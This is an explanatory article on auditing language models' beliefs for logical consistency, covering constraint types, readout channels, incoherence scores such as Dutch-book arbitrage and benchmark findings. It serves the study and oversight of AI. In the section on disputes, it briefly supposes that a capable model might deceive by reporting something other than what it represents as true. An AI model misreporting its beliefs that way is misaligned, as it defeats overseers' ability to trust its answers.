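# Auditing the logical consistency of a language model's beliefs

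## What is a consistency audit of a language model's beliefs?

A consistency audit tests whether a language model's answers to related questions can all be true together. A language model is a program that can answer questions because it has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The auditor asks the model whether each of several related claims is true or false, then compares the answers with one another rather than with a list of correct answers.

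*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example. Macaw, a question-answering model that was then state of the art, answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?", but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" If "a bird has feet" means that every bird does, this is the only one of the eight possible combinations of answers that is contradictory. At least one answer must be wrong, but changing any one of them would remove the contradiction, so the contradiction alone doesn't identify which. Most readers will pick the third because they already know that sparrows have feet. They couldn't rely on such knowledge with an unfamiliar subject, and Mitchell and colleagues note that in these cases it is hard to determine the model's "true" belief.

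A "belief" here is a claim that a system treats as true across questions and uses. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes what that requires in practice. A system that believes eagles are birds should give the same answer when someone rephrases the question, and should also get the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. An audit can begin without settling whether models have beliefs in some fuller sense.

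### The steps of an audit

The auditor chooses the claims, states the constraints that link them, asks the model for its verdict on each claim in a separate session, scores the violations and then interprets them. For questions about future events, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated everything up to the scoring in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They collected base questions from prediction platforms and news articles, and had a language model write more. A model then expanded these into linked groups, such as a question with its negation, or two questions P and Q with "P and Q" and "P or Q". Careless pairing can produce odd questions, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production jumps, so they had a model rate how relevant the paired questions were to each other and kept the best 200 combinations for each kind of check. Another model call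 removed groups that lacked the intended logical form.

A broken constraint counts against the model only if the constraint is true. Many everyday rules have exceptions, so Kassner and colleagues weighted them. In their illustration, breaking the rule that a dog has a tail carries a penalty of 0.8, and breaking the rule that a bird is not a fish carries a penalty of 1. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, mainly used rules without exceptions, accepting that they would find fewer violations so that each one would be a real error.

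Separate sessions are necessary because a model's earlier answers change its later ones if they are in its context. When Kassner and colleagues asked Macaw whether a swallow has gills, it answered yes. When they put the sentence "Swallows are not fish" before the same question, it answered no. Added context like this can help a model answer correctly, but in an audit it would hide the inconsistency, because the test would measure how well the model keeps to what it has just read. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-4 when they told it to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. The share of pairs whose probabilities summed to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 fell from 10.9% to 2.9%.

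The effect is not universal. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on sets of ten linked questions. It violated the negation rule by the same amount whether it received the ten questions one at a time or in one request. Still, an auditor cannot know in advance that a model will behave this way, and separate sessions are easy to run.

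Auditors can score a model by counting the constraints its answers break or by measuring how badly the answers break them. Interpreting the score is harder, partly because many models answer the same question differently from run to run. Auditors therefore repeat identical questions to measure how much disagreement arises by chance. Li and colleagues did this for Jev and found that its negation violations were about five times as large as chance would explain.

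### Kinds of constraint

A set of yes/no answers is consistent if they could all be correct at once under the constraints. Many models can also give a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The matching property for credences is coherence, which means that a single probability distribution yields all of them. Each common type of constraint has one version for yes/no answers and another for credences.

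| Constraint | Example | Yes/no answers | Credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "A sparrow is a bird" and "A sparrow is not a bird" | Exactly one is true | They add up to 1 |
| Implication | "The candidate wins by at least 5%" implies "The candidate wins by at least 1%" | If the first is true, so is the second | The second is at least as high as the first |
| Mutual exclusion | "X is a bird" and "X is a fish" | At most one is true | They add up to 1 or less |
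| Conjunction | "A sparrow has feet and a sparrow has wings", with each half also asked alone | True only if both halves are | No higher than the lower half, and no lower than the two halves' sum minus 1 |
| Equivalence | "Every bird has feet" and "Anything without feet is not a bird" | Both true or both false | They are equal |

Credences reveal conflicts that rounding to yes or no can hide. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that assigns a probability of 0.5 to Donald Trump being elected US president and 0.7 to someone else being elected. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2, so they cannot both be right. The election margins in the table come from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which points out that forecasting systems usually receive each question independently and commonly break even this rule.

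A model can do well on one type of consistency check and poorly on another. In tests by Li and colleagues, the sum of Jev's credences for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064 on average. But when Jev was asked separately about three labels, exactly one of which had to apply, its credences added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Jev was slightly biased towards yes on each label, and the sum of three credences includes that bias three times. An audit that tested only negation would have made Jev look more consistent than it was.

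### Three channels for a verdict

The most direct channel is the stated answer. The auditor asks, and the model writes "yes", "no" or a number such as 0.8.

Token probabilities are the next channel. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The auditor can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" where the answer would begin, whatever the model goes on to write.

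The last channel is the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text. Researchers usually read a verdict from them by training a probe, a small classifier that detects one property.

The channels can disagree sharply. Li and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair asking whether a label applied and the other asking whether it did not. Going by token probabilities, the model answered no to both questions in 196 pairs and yes to both in 4. When the researchers instead asked the same model to write down its probabilities for the same questions, the more common error reversed, with no to both in 10 pairs and yes to both in 47. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly a property of the readout, which seems hard to dispute.

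Activations sometimes hold information that the outputs lack. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how often correct answers ranked above incorrect ones in three open models, using either scores built from token probabilities or a probe on activations. The probe did better in all three models, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so it relied on an answer key.

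Activations aren't a fully reliable guide to the truth either. In Gemma 3 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in the model's stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of it. The paper treats both measures as lossy readouts of something richer inside the model. The same activations only modestly predicted whether the answer was correct. An audit's result therefore depends on both the model and the channel, so audits that use different channels are not directly comparable.

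### Consistency and accuracy

A consistent model can be less accurate than an inconsistent one. Macaw's three answers contradict one another, but two of them are true. A second model could answer that a sparrow is not a bird, that birds have feet, and that a sparrow has no feet. These answers are consistent, but two of them are false. The gap in accuracy can be much larger, because one false answer can make a set of a thousand true ones inconsistent, while a carefully worked-out fiction may contain no contradiction.

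Human judgments can also be consistent without being accurate. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five annotators to judge which of two blog posts was more likely to have been written by a man. The only consistency constraint was that if post A was more likely, post B was not. The human labels satisfied this constraint perfectly but were right 60% of the time on the test set, compared with 50% for guessing.

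*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) reports the opposite case, using a benchmark of 350 families of reworded logic questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.9% on the questions in their basic form, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no problems, but its consistency across whole families was only 60.3%.

Truths never contradict each other, so a fully accurate set of answers is always consistent, and a contradiction under a sound constraint means at least one answer is wrong. When contradictions occur in groups of claims that don't overlap, each group contains at least one separate error. An auditor can therefore count these groups to find the minimum number of errors without knowing any of the right answers. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical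 Question Answering* (2026) advises pairing consistency checks with independent verification where possible.

### Why test without an answer key?

The argument for using such tests to oversee advanced AI goes back to Fluri and colleagues, who asked how people could evaluate a model whose judgement is better than their own. They argued that people can often know how the correct answers to several questions must relate without knowing any of the answers. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whether or not 50% is a good estimate. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. Software engineers have long used the same idea in metamorphic testing, which checks whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program.

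Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a position does not change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, yet they found cases where it changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69%. Such errors were rare, but a novice could recognise them. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-turbo on bail decisions, where the right answer is often contested. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model refused a suspect bail but granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

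In 2023, forecasting was only a stand-in for superhuman ability, because language models predicted events less well than people did. But in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records. On September 5, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Both results come from questions that resolve soon enough to be scored, within four months for the cup.

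Many of the forecasts people most want can't be scored soon, and some can never be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-range, conditional and causal forecasts as areas where nobody yet knows how good the systems are. A conditional forecast might predict what happens to crime if a city cuts police funding, and it can't be scored if the city never does. A consistency check can be run on the day of the forecast because it doesn't need the outcome. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks around questions that resolve only by or in 2028. The checks also still find faults in skilled systems. Yuan and colleagues describe systems that compete with expert human forecasters yet give forecasts that cannot all be correct.

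Fluri and colleagues caution that a model that passes a consistency audit may still have contradictions the audit missed, so passing simple checks is not enough reason to trust it completely. The number of failures found also depends on the search method. When they searched specifically for chess positions that would expose failures, they found up to nine times as many as with random positions.

### What researchers dispute

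One dispute is over what a contradiction reveals about the model. Macaw may have had no settled belief about sparrows' feet, or it may have had one that the question or the channel measured badly. A more capable model might also be deceptive, representing one thing as true and reporting another.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer evidence for the measurement view. They gave models 16 different requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. It ranked those answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This makes it less likely that contradictions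 in the strongest models show an absence of belief, at least in these settings. It is weaker evidence about deception, because a model that consistently misreported its beliefs would be just as predictable.

Researchers also differ over what to do about a contradiction. A point edit changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it gives a new answer on one fact. Consistency repair adjusts a set of related answers, or the model itself, until the answers no longer contradict each other. Kassner and colleagues left the weights alone and revised the answers with an external program, arguing that further training is expensive and risks destabilising the model's performance on other tasks. But any repair has to change at least one of the conflicting answers, and consistency alone doesn't show which one is wrong. Macaw's answers would also be consistent if the repair made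 it deny that a sparrow is a bird, but it would then give two false answers instead of one, with no contradiction left to detect.

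## How is inconsistency measured?

One contradiction shows that an answer is wrong, but comparing two models requires a number. For yes/no answers, this is usually the share of constraints that the model breaks. For credences, an auditor can measure how far they are from the nearest coherent set, or calculate how much money someone could be guaranteed to win by betting against them. The two credence measures are closely related, and some versions of them give the same score.

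### The violation rate

Most constraints between yes/no answers have a condition and a conclusion, as in "if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet". A model can break such a constraint only if it believes the condition. The conditional violation rate is therefore the number of broken constraints divided by the number whose condition the model believes.

Suppose a model answers that a sparrow is a bird and has wings, but that it has no feet, is not a fish and has no gills. Four constraints link these answers:

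| Constraint | Does the model accept the condition? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If a sparrow is a bird, it has wings | Yes | Kept |
| If a sparrow is a bird, it has feet | Yes | Broken |
| If a sparrow is a bird, it is not a fish | Yes | Kept |
| If a sparrow is a fish, it has gills | No | Does not apply |

Kassner and colleagues define a model's consistency score as 1 minus its violation rate, which is the fraction of applicable constraints that the model breaks. If three constraints apply and the model breaks one, the violation rate is one third and the consistency score is two thirds. The score doesn't use their constraint weights, so breaking a rule with many exceptions counts as much as breaking a rule with none.

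The measure comes from Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*. They also defined a global rate, which divides the number of violations by all cases tested, including those where the condition doesn't hold. The global rate would be one quarter in the sparrow example, but the gap between the two rates can be much larger. They studied entailment models, which judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral to another. One of their rules was that if sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A. A model built on BERT, an early language model, broke this rule in 18% of all sentence pairs. It predicted a contradiction in only about 30% of the pairs, and it broke the rule in about 60% of those.

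The conditional rate can miss a model that answers "no" to everything. If a model answers "no" to all five questions about sparrows, it accepts none of the four conditions, so it breaks no constraints, even though it has denied that a sparrow is a bird. Kassner and colleagues added backward rules to discourage this, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, or a cat, or…", continuing through every animal with a tail in their data. A model breaks this rule if it says that a poodle has a tail but denies that it is a dog or any other tailed animal. If the model also denies that a poodle has a tail, the rule doesn't apply. To catch a model that always says "no", an auditor therefore needs constraints that require a "yes" somewhere, such as the constraint that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true. It also helps to report how many constraints applied.

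A model that answers "yes" to everything can also get a misleadingly good score. In the sparrow example, all four constraints would apply, and the model would break only the one about not being a fish. Its violation rate would be one quarter, lower than that of the model whose only mistake was about feet. Kassner and colleagues' main list has 1,836 implications and 776 mutual-exclusion rules. A model that always said "yes" would break all of the exclusions and none of the implications, for a rate of about 30%. To interpret a violation rate, an auditor therefore also needs to know the mix of constraints that produced it.

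### Coherent credences as a set of points

Credences need a different approach, because a model with a credence of 0.7 in a claim doesn't simply accept or reject it. This approach starts with a list of possible worlds, meaning all the ways the claims could turn out together.

In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) use three claims about tomorrow's weather: it will be warm, it will be rainy, and it will be both. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the four possible worlds are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible because the day would be warm and rainy but not both.

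A probability distribution gives each world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The credence in a claim is the total weight of the worlds where the claim is true. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the four worlds give credences of 0.7 for warm, 0.6 for rainy and 0.4 for both. Credences are therefore coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of the possible worlds.

Geometrically, the credences in warm, rainy and both are the coordinates of a point in space, and the four worlds are the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The coherent credences are exactly the points inside the tetrahedron or on its surface. Each face corresponds to one rule of probability. One rule is that the credence in warm plus the credence in rainy, minus the credence in both, is at most 1. The credences 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 break this rule, because 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1,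 so they lie outside the tetrahedron.

No two of those three credences conflict, so an audit that checked them only in pairs would find nothing wrong. The same can happen with larger groups. Checking everything at once soon becomes impractical, since 20 logically unrelated claims already have more than a million possible worlds. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set of claims. Checking all groups up to a fixed size is much easier, so many audits do that, even though it misses contradictions that appear only in larger groups.

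### Distance to the nearest coherent credences

Hess and Levine measure incoherence as the smallest distance from the model's credences to any coherent set. The auditor chooses a function that measures how different two credences are, sums the differences over all the claims, and finds the coherent credences that minimize the total. This minimum is zero only if the model's credences were already coherent.

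Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in a claim A and 0.5 in not-A. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1. If the auditor measures differences by squaring them, the nearest coherent credences are 0.6 and 0.4, each 0.1 lower. Hess and Levine double the squared differences, which gives 2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. For any claim and its negation, with credences p and q, this version of the measure simplifies to (p + q − 1)².

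### Dutch books and arbitrage profit

A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for one side. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its negation. They should be willing to pay 51 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. The two bets cost $1.02 and together pay exactly $1, so the person loses 2 cents whether or not the claim is true.

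Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that credences are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that guarantees the person making it a profit. Isaiah Andrews proposed using this theorem to evaluate language models in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Andrews and Sarkar did so in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), using the size of the guaranteed profit as a score.

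They treat the model's credences as prices. A bet of size b on a claim with credence p costs b × p and pays b if the claim is true. A negative b means selling the bet instead of buying it. Doubling every bet would double the profit, so they cap the total size of the bets at 1. The arbitrage profit is the most that a bettor can be sure of making under that cap:

arbitrage profit = the maximum, over all bets with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1, of the minimum, over all worlds j, of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

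Here Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in world j, and 0 if it is false. The sum is what the bets earn in that world, and the minimum is the bettor's worst case. Finding the best bets is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The unknowns are the size of each bet and the guaranteed profit. The program maximises the guaranteed profit, subject to the condition that the bets earn at least that much in each world.

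In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model predicted a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. Asked separately about the range from −1 to 1, it gave 0.8167, although the two parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722. The bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011 whatever the return is, because one of the narrow bets wins exactly what the bettor owes if the return falls in the wide range, and no bet pays anything if it falls outside.

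The pair with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 is much worse. The bettor sells half a unit on A and half a unit on not-A, collecting 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. Exactly one of the two bets will win, so the bettor pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.10.

The arbitrage profit always equals the smallest distance d such that moving each credence by at most d can make them all coherent. For the pair above, d is 0.1, reached by lowering both credences by that amount. The profit can't exceed d because, at coherent prices, any set of bets has an average profit of zero under the distribution that produced those prices. If the model's prices differ from coherent ones by at most d, bets with a total size of 1 can gain at most d on average, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than an average one. The rest of the proof shows that some set of bets always reaches this limit. Dragonevskiy gives a short version of the proof and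 points out that the result was established years before anyone applied it to language models.

### The logarithmic-market score

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor's profit by imagining a market maker who changes the price as the bettor trades, rather than by capping the total size of the bets. They use a logarithmic market, where, as *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, the bettor earns the difference between the scores of the new and old prices. Moving the price of a claim from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. The inconsistency score is the largest total profit that the bettor can guarantee.

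For a claim and its negation, with credences p and q, Paleka and colleagues derive an exact formula:

score = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the score is about 0.043. The trader earns this by moving the price of A from 0.7 to about 0.604 and the price of not-A from 0.5 to about 0.396. If A is true, the trader loses 0.147 on the first price change and gains 0.190 on the second. If A is false, the trader gains 0.277 on the first and loses 0.234 on the second. The net gain is about 0.043 in both cases.

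This score is also a version of Hess and Levine's measure, with the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of squared differences. The divergence is the extra surprise that someone should expect if they rely on one probability when another is correct. The connection extends beyond pairs. *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) shows that a trader's guaranteed profit in this kind of market cannot exceed the divergence between the market's prices and the nearest coherent ones.

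Paleka and colleagues apply the score to ten kinds of check. The previous section described four of them: negation, paraphrase, implication and conjunction. The other six are below, where "Q if P" means the credence in Q assuming P happens.

| Check | Coherence requires |
|---|---|
| And-or | P + Q = "P and Q" + "P or Q" |
| Or | "P or Q" is no lower than the higher of P and Q, and no higher than their sum |
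| But | "P or Q" = P + "Q but not P" |
| Conditional | "P and Q" = P × "Q if P" |
| Chained conditional | "P, Q and R" = P × "Q if P" × "R if P and Q" |
| Expected evidence | P = "P if Q" × Q + "P if not Q" × (1 − Q) |

To illustrate the last check, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of rain, and that a train has a 50% chance of being late if it rains and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that the train is late must then be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. In checks that include conditional forecasts, the market cancels any bet whose condition doesn't come true, so the trader neither gains nor loses on it.

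This approach measures every check in the same unit, so an auditor can add up the profits. Fluri and colleagues had used a separate formula for each kind of check. The formula for negation was a simple difference, while the one for Bayes' rule, which relates two opposite conditional probabilities, was the square root of a difference between two products. A score of 0.2 on one check therefore didn't represent the same amount of inconsistency as 0.2 on another.

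### Why the scores disagree about extreme probabilities

The three scores don't always rank two contradictions in the same order of severity. Paleka and colleagues compare two pairs of credences in a claim and its negation, 0.5 and 0.6 versus 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Arbitrage profit | Quadratic measure | Logarithmic-market score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
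| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.057 |

The arbitrage profit and the quadratic measure depend only on how far the total is from 1, so each has the same value for the last two pairs. The last pair is more than five times worse than the middle one under the logarithmic score, and also worse than the pair whose total is 0.2 away from 1.

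This is because logarithms respond to ratios. A credence of 0.89 in A implies a credence of 0.11 in not-A, which is 11 times the 0.01 the forecaster gave. In the middle pair, the implied credence in not-A is 0.5 and the stated one is 0.6, a ratio of only 1.2. Hess and Levine give an approximation that shows this effect. When the total is close to 1, the logarithmic score is roughly the quadratic measure divided by (1 − p + q)(1 + p − q). This divisor is close to 1 when both credences are near 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as one credence approaches 1 and the other approaches 0.

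Which ranking is better depends on how people will use the forecasts. Someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster would care much more about the difference between 1% and 11% than about the difference between 50% and 60%. But a single answer can make the average logarithmic score infinite, even over thousands of questions. This happens if a model gives a credence of 1 to both a claim and its negation. The arbitrage profit for the same answer is 0.5, and the quadratic measure is 1.

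The choice of distance also affects which coherent credences are nearest. Hess and Levine consider three events, exactly one of which must happen, with credences of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the nearest coherent credences are 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89. Swapping the two probabilities in the formula gives extreme credences less weight, and the nearest coherent credences become 0.04, 0.30 and 0.66. An auditor who wants to correct a model's answers as well as score them would get very different forecasts from the two versions.

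### What the auditor still has to choose

All of these scores depend on which claims the auditor asks about. Adding claims can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can still make the same bets as before. In the weather example, the credences of 0.7 for warm and 0.6 for rainy allow no profit on their own, but after the model adds a credence of 0.2 for both together, the profit is about 0.033. A model can therefore look less coherent than another simply because it answered more questions. The violation rate can fall as claims are added, since adding a constraint that the model satisfies lowers it.

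The arbitrage profit also doesn't measure how many contradictions a model has. If a model makes the 0.7 and 0.5 mistake on two unrelated claims, its arbitrage profit is still 0.1, because the bettor has to split the same total stake between them. A score that adds up profits or distances would double. The profit does depend on how many claims a contradiction involves. The stock forecasts were off by 0.0334, but the bettor needed three bets to exploit this, so the profit was a third of that.

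It is also unclear whether the answers should have to agree at all. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate requests to a model create separate contexts, and the laws of probability alone don't require credences from different contexts to match. In Dragonevskiy's example, half of the writers in a model's training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it usually write in a different style from those who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability when a question is written in the style of those who assert it. This correctly predicts what the writer would say, but it is incoherent as an answer to whether the claim is true, because the user's style is not evidence either way. The scores are therefore meaningful only if the auditor intends to read the answers as credences that shouldn't depend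 on wording.

Finally, the auditor has to decide how much inconsistency to tolerate, because rounding alone can produce some. Rounding to four decimal places moves each credence by at most 0.00005, so Andrews and Sarkar could attribute at most that much arbitrage profit to rounding. If a model answers in multiples of 5%, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.025, more than twice the profit in their stock example.

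Random variation between runs is harder to deal with. Paleka and colleagues argue that an election model shouldn't be dismissed for giving a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They count a check as failed only if the logarithmic score is at least 0.01, which is about the score for credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation. Their second test compares the error with the noise expected from a forecaster that estimates each probability by simulating the world 400 times. They chose 400 to make the two tests about equally strict, not to estimate how noisy any real model is.

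An auditor can instead ask each question several times and average the answers, but this measures the consistency of the averages rather than of each run. Suppose a model gives credences of 0.7 and 0.5 to a claim and its negation on one run, and 0.5 and 0.3 on another. Each run has an arbitrage profit of 0.1, but the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, which are coherent. Averaging is reasonable if users will see averaged forecasts, but if they will see a single answer, it hides the inconsistency they would encounter.

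The way an auditor summarises the scores can change the conclusion. Fluri and colleagues reported both the average violation and the share of violations above 0.2. On the Bayes' rule check, they ran GPT-4 with its randomness setting at 0 and at 0.5. The higher setting raised the share above 0.2 from 58.8% to 74.5% but lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.23.

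## How consistent are current models?

The best models answer most single questions correctly, but they are much less likely to get every question in a related group right. Much of that gap arises because each additional question is another chance to make an error. If a model answers 98% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all ten questions in a set right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

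If errors are not independent, the share of fully correct sets can be well above the 82% expected for independent errors, but only slightly below it. Suppose a model answers 100 sets of ten questions and gets 20 of the 1,000 answers wrong. If those errors all fall in two sets, 98 sets are fully correct. If they fall in 20 different sets, 80 are. Independent errors come close to this worst case because rare errors seldom land in the same set. The way errors are spread therefore can't explain a score far below 82%, so the model must be less accurate on some of the questions in the set than its headline accuracy suggests.

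### Groups of yes/no questions

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 493 sets of logically related questions, about four to a set. A typical failure is to accept "if A, then B" but reject its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A", which means the same thing. The 18 models tested include GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o3, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B. GPT-4.1 did best, ahead of newer models, with 83.0% accuracy on single questions and 46.7% consistency on whole sets. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, independent errors at that accuracy would give about 49% consistency, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between GPT-4.1's two scores.

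The same paper tests a repair that needs no further training. An entailment model detects answers that contradict each other, and the method revises them. Across 17 models, this raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8. GPT-4o gained the most, at 19.7 points. The average gain is small compared with the original gaps, which ranged from 36 to 57 points.

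On other tests, a model's errors cluster in the same problems. The hard part of the LLMEval-Logic benchmark has 190 problems with about five sub-questions each. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 76.0% of the sub-questions correctly and got 37.5% of the problems fully right. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 26% of the problems fully right. One likely reason for the difference is that a model that misreads a problem gets several of its sub-questions wrong at once.

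GPT-5.4-mini answered all five wordings correctly in 60.3% of the question families in CRTBench, Gu and Chen's benchmark of reworded questions. Its average accuracy over the five wordings works out at about 91%, and independent errors at that rate would give about 62%. The same calculation using only its 98.9% accuracy on the original questions would predict 95%, because the model was much less accurate on some of the rewordings.

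| Benchmark and model | Questions per set | Accuracy per question | Expected share of fully correct sets | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConsistencyBench, GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 83.0% | 49% | 46.7% |
| LLMEval-Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.9 | 76.0% | 26% | 37.5% |
| LLMEval-Logic, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.9 | 68.4% | 15% | 32.6% |
| CRTBench, GPT-5.4-mini (original wording only) | 5 | 98.9% | 95% | 60.3% |
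| CRTBench, GPT-5.4-mini (all wordings) | 5 | about 91% | 62% | 60.3% |
| CRTBench, GPT-5.4 (all wordings) | 5 | about 97% | 86% | 86.6% |

Therefore, only GPT-5.4-mini's failure is far beyond the baseline, and only if the baseline comes from the original wording. This is still a real inconsistency, since all five wordings concern the same facts, but it arises because certain logical forms are harder for the model.

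### Which rewordings cause trouble

GPT-5.4-mini answered both the original question and its passive-voice version correctly 98.7% of the time. The figure was 84.6% for double negations and 72.4% for contrapositives. In one of Gu and Chen's examples, the original question has two premises, that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version replaces the first premise with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The correct answer to both versions is yes.

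The other models did better over whole families. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 96.9%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 89.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 at 86.9% and GPT-5.4 at 86.6%.

More reasoning had mixed effects. When Gu and Chen set reasoning effort to high, GPT-5.4-mini rose from 60.3% to 85.4%, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on questions with stacked negations. On questions about "all" and "some", it fell from 92% to 20% because it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times in 250 questions and was wrong every time. Asking the models to think step by step added only 1.4 points for GPT-5.4-mini and nothing for GPT-5.4. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* reports that, across four models, step-by-step prompting reduced contradictions in deductive questions but increased them in abductive ones, which ask for the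 best explanation of some facts.

Gu and Chen count a family as consistent only if all five answers are right, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to every equivalent wording would fail. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate agreement from correctness. They described a line of 4 to 1,024 people by saying who was in front of whom, then asked about the two people at the ends. In a second version of each puzzle, they reworded statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffled their order. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, the mini version of each, and Qwen3.5 27B and 9B.

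When the puzzles involved 4 people, GPT-4.1 got both versions right 97.0% of the time. With 1,024 people, that fell to 56.8%, and it got exactly one version right in another 32.7% of pairs. Average accuracy can hide this kind of instability. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original puzzles and 72.0% on the reworded ones, yet it got exactly one of the two right in 33% of pairs. That is below the 41% expected if its errors on the two versions were independent.

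Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at several levels of reasoning effort. On lines of up to 1,024 people, its answers to the original and reworded versions agreed 79% of the time with no reasoning and 99% with high effort. On lines of 2,048 people, agreement at high effort was only 67%, and accuracy was 94% on the original version and 65% on the reworded one. These longer puzzles also presented the information differently, so length may not be the only cause. At low effort, the two answers agreed more often, in 82.5% of pairs, but accuracy was only 64.5% and 53.0%. A model that favoured one answer whatever the question would be expected to show almost as much agreement.

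### Very easy and very hard questions

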